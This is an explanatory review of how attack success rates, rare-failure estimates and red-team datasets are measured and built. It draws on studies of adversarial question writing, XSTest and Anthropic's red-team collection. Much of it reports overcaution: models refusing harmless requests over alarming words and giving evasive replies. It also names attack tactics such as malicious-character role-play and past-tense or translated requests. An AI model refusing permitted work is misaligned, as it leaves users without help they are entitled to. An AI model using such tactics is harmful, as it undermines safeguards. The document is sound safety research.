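Attack success rates are often used to compare systems. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these comparisons are unsound, and treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on what counts as success, which harmful goals the attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions they work under, such as their resources and whether they developed the attacks on the target or on another model. It also depends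 on how the results of several attempts at one goal are combined. Two rates can be compared if they meet two conditions:

- **Conceptual coherence:** the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. In a medical trial, nobody would compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, however many patients took part.
- **Measurement validity:** each rate must be an accurate measurement of its underlying probability.

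The choice of goals alone can change the measured success rate. Suppose attacks aimed at one kind of goal succeed 5% of the time and attacks aimed at another succeed 50% of the time. For the same system, a team that aims 80% of its attempts at the first kind and the rest at the second would report a rate of 14%, while a team with the reverse split would report 41%.

The number of attempts matters as much. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 attempts, so a rate based on one attempt per goal can't be compared with one that counts any success in 50. Even two systems with the same one-attempt rate can differ greatly after repeated attempts. If 10 of 100 harmful prompts always succeed and the rest never do, the rate is 10% after one attempt and still 10% after 20. If every prompt has a 10% chance of succeeding each time, the rate is 10% after one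 attempt and 88% after 20. Chouldechova and colleagues found signs of this difference in a test with 100 prompts. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's answers more random, hardly changed the average one-attempt rate except at the highest settings, but it made the success probabilities of individual prompts vary much more.

Measurement errors often come from the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded. Suppose an automated judge recognizes 95% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed ones as successes. A system with a true rate of 1% gets a measured rate of 5.9%, and a system with a true rate of 2% gets 6.8%. The second is twice as vulnerable but looks only 15% worse. A larger sample or a significance test doesn't help, because these address random variation, not systematic error.

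Running both systems with the same goals, number of attempts and judge removes many of these problems, but the judge may still misread one system's style of answer more often than the other's. The definition of success can also be wrong. Most studies of this kind equate safety with refusing harmful requests, and Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this.

### Estimating very rare failures

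Some failures are too rare to find by random sampling. If a team tests 3,000 random requests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million requests without a failure. At a rate of one in a million, a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would still fail 100 times a day.

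Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating such rates against known values. They gave small language models with one, two or four layers random strings of tokens (words or parts of words) drawn from eight specified distributions. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token as its next output. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

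Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from a changed distribution in which the event is more common, and weight each result by the input's probability in the original distribution divided by its probability in the changed one. Suppose the event's true probability is one in a million. A random sample of 65,536 inputs has only a 6% chance of containing it. If the event occurs in 10% of draws from the changed distribution, and each input that causes it is 100,000 times as common there as in the original, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000. The estimate is then 10% of 1/100,000, or one in a million, and it is precise because a sample of the same size contains about 6,500 occurrences.

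The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary inputs, on which the event doesn't occur. One records the model's internal state just before its output for each random input and splits that state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial states, and counts how many would produce the event. This works only if the two parts are close to independent. The other, simpler method assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score follows a bell curve, and calculates the probability from the curve's tail.

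Importance sampling generally did better than extrapolation, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton scored the methods by the ratio between the true and estimated probabilities, using a formula that penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so they first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A team measuring an unknown failure rate would not have the true probabilities needed to fit that formula.

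Importance sampling also has to find inputs that cause the failure. If the search misses them, the estimate is too low, as it is when a selection rule never picks part of a pool for labeling. For this reason, Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, even though it performed worse than importance sampling.

These methods are hard to use on a chatbot mainly because they need the probability of every possible input, which nobody can specify for real users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) avoids the problem by fixing the request and estimating how often the model's random sampling produces a harmful answer. Its method steers the model toward the harmful behavior, samples answers from the steered version, and weights them to estimate the original model's rate. Both versions assign a probability to every answer, so the weights can be calculated exactly.

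In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues use a limited set of test requests to forecast risk across a whole deployment. They estimate the probability that each test request produces the behavior, then apply extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to the highest of these probabilities to forecast how high they will go among many more requests. In a simplified version, suppose that of 1,000 test requests, 100 have a probability of at least one in a billion, 10 have at least one in 100 million, and one has at least one in 10 million. If the probability keeps rising tenfold each time the share of requests shrinks tenfold, the worst of a million requests would produce the behavior about once in 10,000 attempts.

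The forecast depends on accurate probabilities for the test requests, and on those requests coming from the same distribution as requests in deployment. Attackers can break the second assumption. Wu and Hilton point out that inputs that are very rare in one distribution can become much more common when someone chooses them on purpose. If a working attack spreads online, a request that nobody sent during testing may arrive thousands of times a day.

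## What happens when people write examples to fool a model

Red-teamers write prompts to fool a particular model and often keep the ones that work. The closest controlled experiments use reading tasks, where other people can check whether an answer is right. Researchers pay one group to fool a model and another to write normally, then train the same model separately on each group's examples.

Active learning selects examples from an existing pool, but adversarial data collection has no pool to choose from. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) describes it as building a dataset from scratch. The data can become skewed when writers see the model's answers and change what they write, and again if the collector discards every example the model got right. Importance weights can't undo either change.

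### A randomized study

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, ran a study with 984 people, 741 of whom wrote questions. They randomly assigned each writer to fool BERT, fool ELECTRA or write questions with no model involved. All three groups worked on the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Writers made up five questions per passage and highlighted the answers in the text. The task paid $0.75, and writers in the two fooling groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay.

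The researchers then built three training sets of equal size for BERT:

1. They found every passage on which at least one question had fooled BERT, and counted how many of the five had done so.
2. The "fooled" set contained exactly those questions.
3. The "random draw" set contained the same number of questions per passage, drawn at random from the five that the BERT group had written, whether or not they fooled BERT.
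4. The "normal" set contained the same number per passage, drawn at random from the five that the normal group had written.

Each set had about 11,300 training questions, and the same procedure for ELECTRA gave sets of about 14,600. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on the sets, ten times each, and measured exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the recorded answer.

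Training on the fooled set helped most on other adversarial questions. Three earlier test sets contained questions that people had written to fool RoBERTa, BERT and BiDAF (an older and weaker reading model) respectively. RoBERTa scored higher on these sets after training on the fooled set than after training on the normal set, by 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points according to the paper's text, though the scores in its table put the second gain at 10.2. BERT gained much less. On the questions written to fool BERT, it scored 14.6% after training on the fooled set and 14.0% after training on the normal one. On those written to fool BiDAF, it did worse after training on the fooled set, scoring 25.1% against 30.1%.

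The result mostly reversed on 12 other question-answering datasets, which cover subjects such as biomedicine, trivia and news. BERT trained on normal questions did significantly better on 9 of the 12, and by more than 10 points on 6 of them. On the biomedical set, BioASQ, it scored 35.1%, compared with 23.5% after training on the fooled set. The main exception was DROP, where RoBERTa scored 34.1% with the fooled set and 24.4% with the normal one. But DROP's question writers also worked against a model, so it is more like the adversarial test sets than the other 11.

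### Filtering on success

The random draw separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the successes. The table shows exact-match scores averaged over the 12 outside datasets. "Original" means the 23,100 questions that the researchers had trained BERT and ELECTRA on before the study began.

| Training questions | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled BERT | 23.4% | 38.0% |
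| Random draw from the same writers | 30.2% | 42.6% |
| Normal | 33.2% | 43.9% |
| Original only | 20.2% | 46.6% |
| Original + fooled BERT | 29.3% | 42.2% |
| Original + random draw | 33.6% | 47.0% |
| Original + normal | 35.4% | 47.7% |

The random draw did better than the fooled set and slightly worse than the normal one. For both models, keeping only the successes accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap between the fooled set and the normal set. The random draw even beat the fooled set on most of the earlier adversarial questions. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

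The comparison probably understates the harm from the filter, because the two training sets differ in at most a third of their questions. The fooled questions came from 3,412 passages, about 3.3 of the five questions on each, so at least two-thirds of a random draw from the same passages would also have fooled BERT. However, a few bad runs may explain some of BERT's loss with the fooled set. Its BioASQ score had a standard deviation of 6.0 points over the ten runs, compared with 2.1 with the normal set. RoBERTa's scores varied much less, and the two sets ranked in the same order.

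The fooled set also had fewer of some common kinds of question. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 questions began with "when" in the normal set, 103 in the random draw and 50 in the fooled set. In the same order, "who" questions fell from 220 to 182 to 159, while "what" questions rose from 416 to 492 to 587. BERT was probably good at finding dates and people, and the lower counts in the random draw suggest that writers noticed this and asked about other things. The filter then removed many of the "when" questions they still wrote. A model trained on the fooled set therefore gets about a third as many "when" questions as one trained on the normal set.

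Keeping only the examples that fool the model can also collect wrong labels, as hard-example mining does. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) measured this in natural language inference, where a model reads a passage and decides whether a second statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. The model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.5% of examples, but other people confirmed the writer's label in only about half of those cases, or 9.5% of all examples. The rest were wrong, unclear or disputed.

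### Mixing in ordinary data

When trained only on questions written to fool a model, BERT correctly answered 34.5% of held-out questions from the original dataset. Adding the original questions to the training set raised this to 72.2%, close to the 73.3% it reached when trained on the original questions alone.

The loss on the 12 outside datasets was harder to remove. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% after training on the original questions alone, 42.2% when the 11,300 fooled questions were added, and 47.0% when the random draw was added instead. BERT gained from the fooled questions, but it started from a much lower score, and normal questions helped it more. RoBERTa kept its advantage on the earlier adversarial sets after the mixing, but ELECTRA did not.

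### Fooling a stronger model

The strength of the model that writers try to beat also matters. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) collected three sets of 10,000 training questions, one set that fooled each of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They compared these with 10,000 questions on the same passages from SQuAD, a standard reading dataset written without a model. The table shows word-overlap F1, which is more lenient than exact match because it gives partial credit for answers that share words with the recorded one.

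| Training questions | RoBERTa on ordinary SQuAD questions | RoBERTa on questions that fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from SQuAD | 82.8 | 22.1 |
| 10,000 that fooled BiDAF | 80.0 | 39.9 |
| 10,000 that fooled BERT | 75.1 | 38.8 |
| 10,000 that fooled RoBERTa | 72.1 | 41.0 |
| All 87,599 from SQuAD | 86.3 | 26.7 |
| All of SQuAD + 10,000 that fooled RoBERTa | 86.5 | 45.9 |

RoBERTa lost more on ordinary questions when it was trained on questions written to fool a stronger model. Training on questions that fooled the weak BiDAF model gave nearly all of the gain on hard questions, with a loss of less than three points on ordinary ones. With nine ordinary questions for every adversarial one, the loss on SQuAD vanished and the gain on hard questions remained. That mixture has a much smaller share of adversarial questions than the two-to-one mixture in the randomized study. Bartolo and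 colleagues tested the mixtures only on SQuAD and on adversarial questions, not on outside datasets.

Faulty questions may explain part of the trend. When three other people tried to answer each test question, at least one gave the recorded answer for 88% of the questions written against BiDAF and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. The researchers removed the rest from the test sets but didn't check the training questions in the same way.

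Some questions also fooled a model only because of how one training run turned out. A BERT model retrained on the same data with a different random start correctly answered 19% of the test questions that had fooled the original BERT, and the figure for RoBERTa was 16%. Examples that an active learner chooses can likewise suit one model and not another. Bartolo and colleagues suggest having writers try to fool several models at once. Nie and colleagues did this in their later rounds by picking a different model at random for each attempt.

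Questions can also stop being hard as models improve. After training on ordinary SQuAD questions and questions that fooled BiDAF, RoBERTa scored 69.7 on test questions that had also fooled BiDAF, while people scored 78.5. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) compares people and models on several adversarial datasets and finds that one contains questions on which the models do better than people.

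### Many rounds of collection

The most favorable results come from repeating the process. After each round, the researchers add the new examples to the training data, train a better model and ask writers to fool it. Writers then have to find new weaknesses, and over time the examples should cover more of the task.

Nie and colleagues ran three rounds and collected about 163,000 training examples, which they used to replace about a sixth of an ordinary training set of 943,000 examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on held-out adversarial examples rose from 48.0% to 73.3% for the first round, from 24.8% to 42.4% for the second, and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the third. Its accuracy on two ordinary test sets barely changed, going from 93.2% to 93.3% on the first and staying at 90.8% on the second. When trained only on the adversarial examples, RoBERTa scored 83.5% on the first ordinary test set, compared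 with 92.6% after training on ordinary data.

The training set in that study included the attempts that failed to fool the model, which made up more than four-fifths of the total. In a separate comparison, Nie and colleagues found that confirmed successes were much better training data than unconfirmed examples. Their test sets contained only confirmed successes, so the comparison favored training data of the same kind and does not necessarily contradict the randomized study.

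Wallace and colleagues tested the idea over 20 rounds, with the same kind of task but only two labels, for whether or not the statement follows from the passage. They used just ten passages so that writers could nearly exhaust the ways of asking about each one. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model retrained on the new data after every round. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other people checked all the labels. As in the three-round study, the training data included attempts that hadn't fooled the model.

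The test set consisted of about 1,000 statements that the researchers and other specialists had written about the same ten passages without using a model. The model trained on normal statements was the most accurate for the first four rounds, then leveled off while the others kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained against the changing opponent made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on normal statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. ALBERT, a different model that had played no part in the collection, also did better when trained on the statements written against the changing opponent, but by a smaller margin (85.8% against 83.1%).

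The adversarial statements were more varied, with 25,600 different word pairs against 23,300 in a normal set of the same size. Their labels were also harder to guess without the passage. A model that saw only the statement guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the normal set. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much because people needed longer to write and check it.

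The gain did not extend beyond the ten passages. On two outside test sets, the models from all three groups did about as well as the starting model, which had seen none of the new data. Wallace and colleagues collected 1,100 statements per passage for each method. Covering the randomized study's 10,000 passages at that density would take 11 million statements per method. A chatbot's users can ask about anything, so no team could cover their requests as thoroughly as the writers covered ten passages.

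### Evidence from current language models

These experiments used models that are small and old by 2026 standards. Two recent papers provide evidence about larger models, though neither is a randomized comparison of writers.

*HLE-Verified* (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of very hard questions for leading models, and corrected faulty questions and answers. Eight models then scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items that had been faulty. Humanity's Last Exam is a test rather than training data, but the result suggests that wrong labels remain a serious problem in collections of questions that strong models fail.

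*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that adversarial training of current language models doesn't carry over well to attacks outside the training data. A small, fixed set of attacks can't cover the variety of natural language, so the average loss on that set is a poor estimate of the risk over all harmful requests. Models trained this way can still fail when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or translates it. These failures are consistent with the lack of improvement outside the ten passages, but they don't settle whether current models also lose accuracy on ordinary questions, as the models in the randomized study did. The paper proposes replacing the fixed set with a model that generates varied prompts for a given harmful response, so that training covers more of the requests that could lead to it.

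## What to expect from safety datasets built by red-teaming

Red-team data combine several of the skews found so far. Almost every prompt is harmful, the writers react to the model's answers, and the collectors often keep only what worked. If the results for classifiers and reading questions carry over, four things should be true of a model trained on such data:

1. It refuses harmless requests that share words or topics with the harmful ones in its training set.
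2. It stays weak on harms that no red-teamer tried.
3. Its replies to harmful requests depend on which replies the collectors kept.
4. It improves most against attacks similar to those it trained on.

### How red-teamers collect data

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, documented one large collection in detail. At the AI company Anthropic, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get a chatbot to behave badly. Each attempt went as follows:

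1. The worker wrote a short description of the plan and opened a conversation, without knowing which of several models was answering.
2. At each turn the model gave two replies, and the worker picked the more harmful one.
3. The conversation continued from that reply, usually for no more than four turns.
4. The worker rated the attempt from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

Anthropic used the workers' picks to train a preference model, which scores replies by how harmless people would find them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the chatbot to write replies that score higher.

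The workers rated about 35% of their own attempts as successful. Reviewers who read 1,000 of the conversations often disagreed with the workers and with each other. Agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to success or failure. Red-team labels are therefore noisy before anyone selects among them.

### Words that become grounds for refusal

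Suppose a trait, such as a violent verb, occurs in 60% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, and 1 request in 1,000 is harmful. A million requests then include 600 harmful ones with the trait and 19,980 harmless ones, so only 2.9% of the requests with the trait are harmful.

A training set of 9,000 harmful prompts from red-teaming and 1,000 plain harmless ones would contain 5,400 harmful prompts with the trait and 20 harmless ones, so 99.6% of the prompts with the trait would be harmful. Hard-example mining shifts the log-odds in the same way, but by less. Adding 1,000 borderline benign prompts, which are harmless requests that all have the trait, would lower the share to 84%. Bringing it back to 2.9% would take about 180,000 of them.

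In the original set, 79% of the prompts without the trait are harmful too, so a model trained on it alone would learn to refuse nearly everything. Developers therefore mix safety data into a larger set of ordinary instructions. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) varied that mixture in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They took 2,000 random questions from Anthropic's red-team collection, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe replies, most of which were refusals. They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained three small language models on each mixture.

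The table applies the trait's assumed frequencies to those mixtures.

| Safety examples added | Harmful share of prompts with the trait | Harmful share of prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 43% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 2.0% |
| 2,000 | 75% | 3.9% |

On these figures, a model trained with 2,000 safety examples should refuse requests with the trait and answer the rest. Bianchi and colleagues found something close to this. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the models' replies to malicious instructions much less harmful. With 2,000, the main model refused more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Its scores on three standard benchmarks barely changed, because those questions don't look dangerous.

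The harmless prompts came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The finished test has 250 safe prompts of ten kinds, including harmless uses of violent words ("kill a Python process"), questions about video games and questions about historical events. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, most of them made by changing a few words of a safe one, to detect models that answer everything. The researchers read every reply and counted both full refusals and partial ones, in which the model declines and then answers anyway.

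| Model | Safe prompts: full refusal | Safe prompts: partial refusal | Unsafe prompts: full refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that put a violent act in a harmless setting such as a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, in which a model reacts to particular words instead of the meaning of the whole request. They suspect that words like "killing" appeared mostly in unsafe contexts in Llama 2's safety data, but they couldn't check because Meta hasn't published that data.

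The training mix can't be the whole explanation, because removing the system prompt cut Llama 2's full refusals from 38% to 14% without changing the model. GPT-4's refusals were concentrated in one category, private details of fictional characters, where it refused about half the prompts. That looks more like a cautious privacy policy than a general reaction to alarming words, although some of its other refusals showed lexical overfitting.

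Meta's own report, *Llama 2* (2023), gives more direct evidence about training data. As Meta increased the share of safety data, the model wrongly refused more ordinary requests and more requests from a borderline set. Even with all the safety data included, it wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary requests, but the rate was far higher on the borderline set. The report notes that the model had trouble with words such as "bomb" that are common in unsafe text.

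The gap between the two sets affects how to interpret any over-refusal benchmark. XSTest's prompts are selected examples too, because people wrote them to look dangerous. In the trait example, a model that refuses every request with the trait would fail on all the borderline prompts but refuse only 2% of harmless requests in use. The benchmark score is useful for comparing models, or versions of one model, but not for estimating how often a model wrongly refuses users. Röttger and colleagues also point out that failing on a kind of prompt reveals a specific weakness, but passing doesn't rule out that weakness elsewhere.

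The share of safety data a model needs can depend on its size. In Meta's experiments for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), models with 8 billion parameters needed a larger share of safety data than models with 70 billion to become comparably safe. Keeping both unsafe answers and false refusals low was also harder with the smaller models.

The problem persists in recent experiments. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on different amounts of safety data, with safety replies that contained only a statement of refusal, only the reason for declining, or both. The table shows the share of XSTest's safe prompts that the model answered.

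| Safety examples | Refusal statement only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

When the training replies contained only refusal statements, quadrupling the safety data halved the share of safe prompts the model answered. Training on only the reasons for refusing avoided this decline, and the model still complied with no more than 6% of the requests in two harmful sets. The odds attached to a word therefore can't be the only cause of the decline, since changing the replies made as much difference as changing the number of examples. Replies that explain what is wrong with a request may teach the model to respond to the harm itself, while with a stock refusal it can learn to give the same reply to any alarming word.

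Researchers still disagree about what causes over-refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces it to cues in harmful training prompts that the model learns to associate with refusing, even though some of the cues are harmless in themselves. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also points to overgeneralization, from meanings as well as words. But *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) argues that existing remedies do not explain much of why models trained on correct labels still refuse harmless requests. The trait example partly explains this, because all its labels are correct and its skew comes entirely from which prompts are in the set.

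Classifiers trained on red-team data can fail in the same way. Bianchi and colleagues trained a model to score how harmful a reply is, using only Anthropic's red-team conversations, and it rated replies to ordinary instructions as harmful. When they trained another version with 2,000 ordinary helpful replies added as harmless examples, it recognized ordinary replies as harmless.

### Harms nobody tried

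Anthropic gave its red-teamers a short list of example topics and otherwise let them choose. Ganguli and colleagues then had reviewers tag 1,000 randomly chosen attempts with up to two of 20 topics each. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, non-violent unethical behavior such as lying, and bullying. Child abuse, self-harm, human trafficking and terrorism were among the less common. The tag "other" was also frequent, so the list missed some of the topics red-teamers tried.

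The researchers saw no attempts to make the models write malicious programs, though the models had been trained partly on Python code. Anthropic's own staff also found successful kinds of attack that the released dataset lacked, such as asking the model to play a malicious character.

The attempts are less varied than their number suggests, because about 50 of the workers made about 80% of them. If one person in 100 would think of trying a particular harm, the chance that nobody thinks of it is about 4% in a group of 324 but 61% in a group of 50. The pay also encouraged repetition. Workers on the main platform earned a fixed amount for every five conversations, and some kept reusing a template, changing only the group they asked the model to insult.

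People who reuse a dataset inherit its gaps. Bianchi and colleagues built both their safety examples and their first harm scorer from Anthropic's collection. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of how practitioners build such data, found that reusing a dataset often meant adopting its definitions and categories of harm. One participant used OpenAI's moderation tool to pick out adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose replies a second classifier rated as harmful. This discards any harm that either tool fails to recognize. It also adds a filter on success, which caused most of the damage in the randomized study of question writers.

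Directed red-teaming can fill known gaps. *StepSafe* (2026) starts with categorized records of unsafe behavior by AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It adds 512 unsafe records from red-teaming, concentrated on violations that were rare in the original records. The share of reporting faults grew 7.9-fold, failures to keep track of the state of a task 3.6-fold, and failures in responding to incidents 3.2-fold. The share of violations that began with a user's request fell.

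This deliberate skew is reasonable when the purpose is to cover rare failures, but the new shares can't be used to estimate how often agents fail in each way. Red-teamers who work from a list of categories also look only for harms that someone has already named. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* describes the same trade-off for a participant who fixed 22 categories in advance. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list with open-ended attempts, since people may find attacks that the list omits.

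The evidence for the second prediction is indirect. These studies show which harms a dataset lacks, but they don't train a model on the dataset and then test it on the missing harms.

### Which replies the collectors kept

In Anthropic's red-team conversations, every turn after the first followed the more harmful of two replies. This was a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it limits what can be learned from the data. Suppose 30% of a model's replies to a harmful request are good, meaning they decline it and explain why. If the conversation continues from the worse of two replies, it follows a good one only when both are good, which happens 9% of the time. If it continued from the better one, it would follow a good one 51% of the time.

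*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) reports that many early models gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers had wanted a model that could explain why a request was harmful and perhaps talk the user out of it. They concluded that, beyond the first turn, their models had never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful request looks like. The data covered what to avoid but gave little guidance on what to do instead.

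Bai and colleagues give a second cause of evasiveness. A model can get a very good harmlessness score by saying that it can't answer, which only requires recognizing harmful requests. Being helpful is harder to learn. During training, the model's harmlessness scores reached the upper tail of the scores in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the normal range. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. This didn't change the red-team conversations, so the balance between the two goals must account for some of the evasiveness.

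A later Anthropic paper, *Constitutional AI* (2022), attributes the evasiveness to crowdworkers rewarding evasive replies to harmful inputs. Another result from Ganguli and colleagues fits this account. One of their systems wrote 16 replies, ranked them with the preference model and showed only the two least harmful. Its replies also tended to be evasive, even without reinforcement learning to push it too far, which suggests that the preference model itself favored evasion.

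Separating these causes would require collecting the same conversations twice and changing only the reply they continue from, which nobody has done. The dataset's creators support the third prediction and now recommend continuing from the better reply, but the prediction has not been tested in a controlled experiment. Their fix can also confuse workers. Some made mistakes in early versions of the task, which asked them to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply.

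Models can also copy the wording of the replies kept in a dataset. Bianchi and colleagues tested MPT-7b-chat, a chatbot whose training data included Anthropic's preference conversations. It often responded to malicious instructions by claiming not to understand the question, which is a common reply in that data. Its replies were slightly more harmful on average than those of a model trained with 500 purpose-written safety examples. Anthropic warns against training chatbots directly on the conversations because many of the replies are harmful.

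### Robustness to familiar attacks

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, 2022) tested adversarial training for safety on an artificial task with a clear definition of failure. A language model continues a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier has to block any continuation in which a character is injured.

The first classifier trained on 166,210 labeled examples from fan fiction. Contractors then looked for injuries that it scored as safe, and the researchers retrained it on what they found. The attacks came in three rounds:

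1. People wrote 1,492 examples by hand.
2. A language model paraphrased successful attacks, adding 12,514 examples.
3. People rewrote 4,904 examples with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

Each new set replaced an equal number of ordinary examples, so differences between classifiers didn't come from the amount of data.

Contractors using the tool took 13 minutes to find a new failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes after all three rounds. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The final classifier also blocked many attacks written against earlier versions. The gains extended beyond exact copies of past attacks, since training on the handwritten and paraphrased examples already made the tool-assisted attack slower.

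But the contractors attacked in much the same way before and after. Using the same tool with their own strategies, the researchers found more serious failures than the contractors had, including direct descriptions of injury. Attacks written against the final classifier also worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. So most of the remaining weaknesses were old ones that three rounds of attacks had not reached, as the prediction about untried harms would suggest.

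Performance on ordinary inputs didn't change measurably. In a new sample of about 100,000 story continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. The original blocked 25.5% of the harmless continuations, and the final one blocked 24.5%. The randomized study, in contrast, found a loss on outside datasets. The mixture is a likely reason for the difference, since adversarial examples made up only about 11% of the final training set, close to the one-in-ten mixture that didn't reduce performance on ordinary reading questions. The test couldn't detect small changes in missed injuries, though, because with only two misses the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

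Changes smaller than a new attack strategy can also reduce the benefit. Bianchi and colleagues trained one set of models on harmful requests phrased as questions and another on the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained on questions complied more often with malicious instructions. More recent models show the same kind of failure when requests are translated or put into the past tense.

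Safety measures that do well on a fixed test can also fail against human red-teamers. Ganguli and colleagues compared a plain language model with one whose prompt contained 14 example conversations showing helpful and harmless behavior. In Anthropic's earlier work, adding such examples had made replies to a fixed set of test prompts much less toxic. Against red-teamers, the examples made no clear difference, perhaps because the fixed test prompts were less adversarial.

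### Adding harmless look-alikes and ordinary requests

The most direct way to reduce over-refusal is to add harmless prompts that share the suspicious trait. *StepSafe* pairs each red-teamed violation with a matched benign record. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) builds the WildJailbreak training set from attack tactics found in real use, and includes contrasting harmless prompts for the same reason. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) proposes a contrastive training method to reduce over-refusal, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* reports a better balance between blocking attacks and answering harmless requests when training accounts for the trigger cues.

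Markov and colleagues found that an early version of OpenAI's content filter confidently classified the phrase "black women" as hateful. In one public dataset, 17 of the 21 examples containing "all immigrants" were hateful, so a model could learn to treat the phrase alone as hateful. To look for such shortcuts, the researchers repeatedly deleted words from a training text for as long as the filter still gave it a high score. The remaining text averaged 16 characters, down from 722. They estimated that about 97% of these remnants were unsafe in their own right, and reviewed the other 3% by hand.

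They then generated pairs of sentences from templates, with the same insult following a group of people in one version and a random object in the other. Only the version about people counts as hateful, so neither the insult nor the group is enough on its own. Later they added labeled requests from OpenAI's own traffic. The table gives the filter's area under the precision-recall curve on a validation set from that traffic. This measures how well the filter ranked undesired texts above the rest, and 1 is perfect.

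| Category | 90,000 public examples | + 69,000 synthetic examples | + 60,000 production requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic contrasts helped with hate, the category they were written for, but ranking got worse for graphic violence. A smaller number of production requests brought a larger gain in all four categories. These requests match the population the filter has to work on, and no set of templates is likely to anticipate all the ways users phrase things. Performance fell when the researchers added twice as many unreviewed synthetic examples as they had in their existing labeled set.

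The researchers drew requests for labeling from the mixture of random, high-scoring and uncertain traffic. They also reweighted the selected requests by metadata, such as the group each belonged to, using the square root of the group's size so that large groups wouldn't crowd out small ones. If one group supplied 10,000 requests and another 100, their ratio would fall from 100:1 to 10:1. The researchers changed the mixture over time as traffic shifted and some categories needed more work.

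The comparison doesn't show which of the three parts mattered most. The mixture is still skewed, so the filter's scores need recalibrating before anyone reads them as probabilities. The pipeline also needs a running product with traffic to sample, whereas red-teaming can start before launch.

### When refusing too often is worth it

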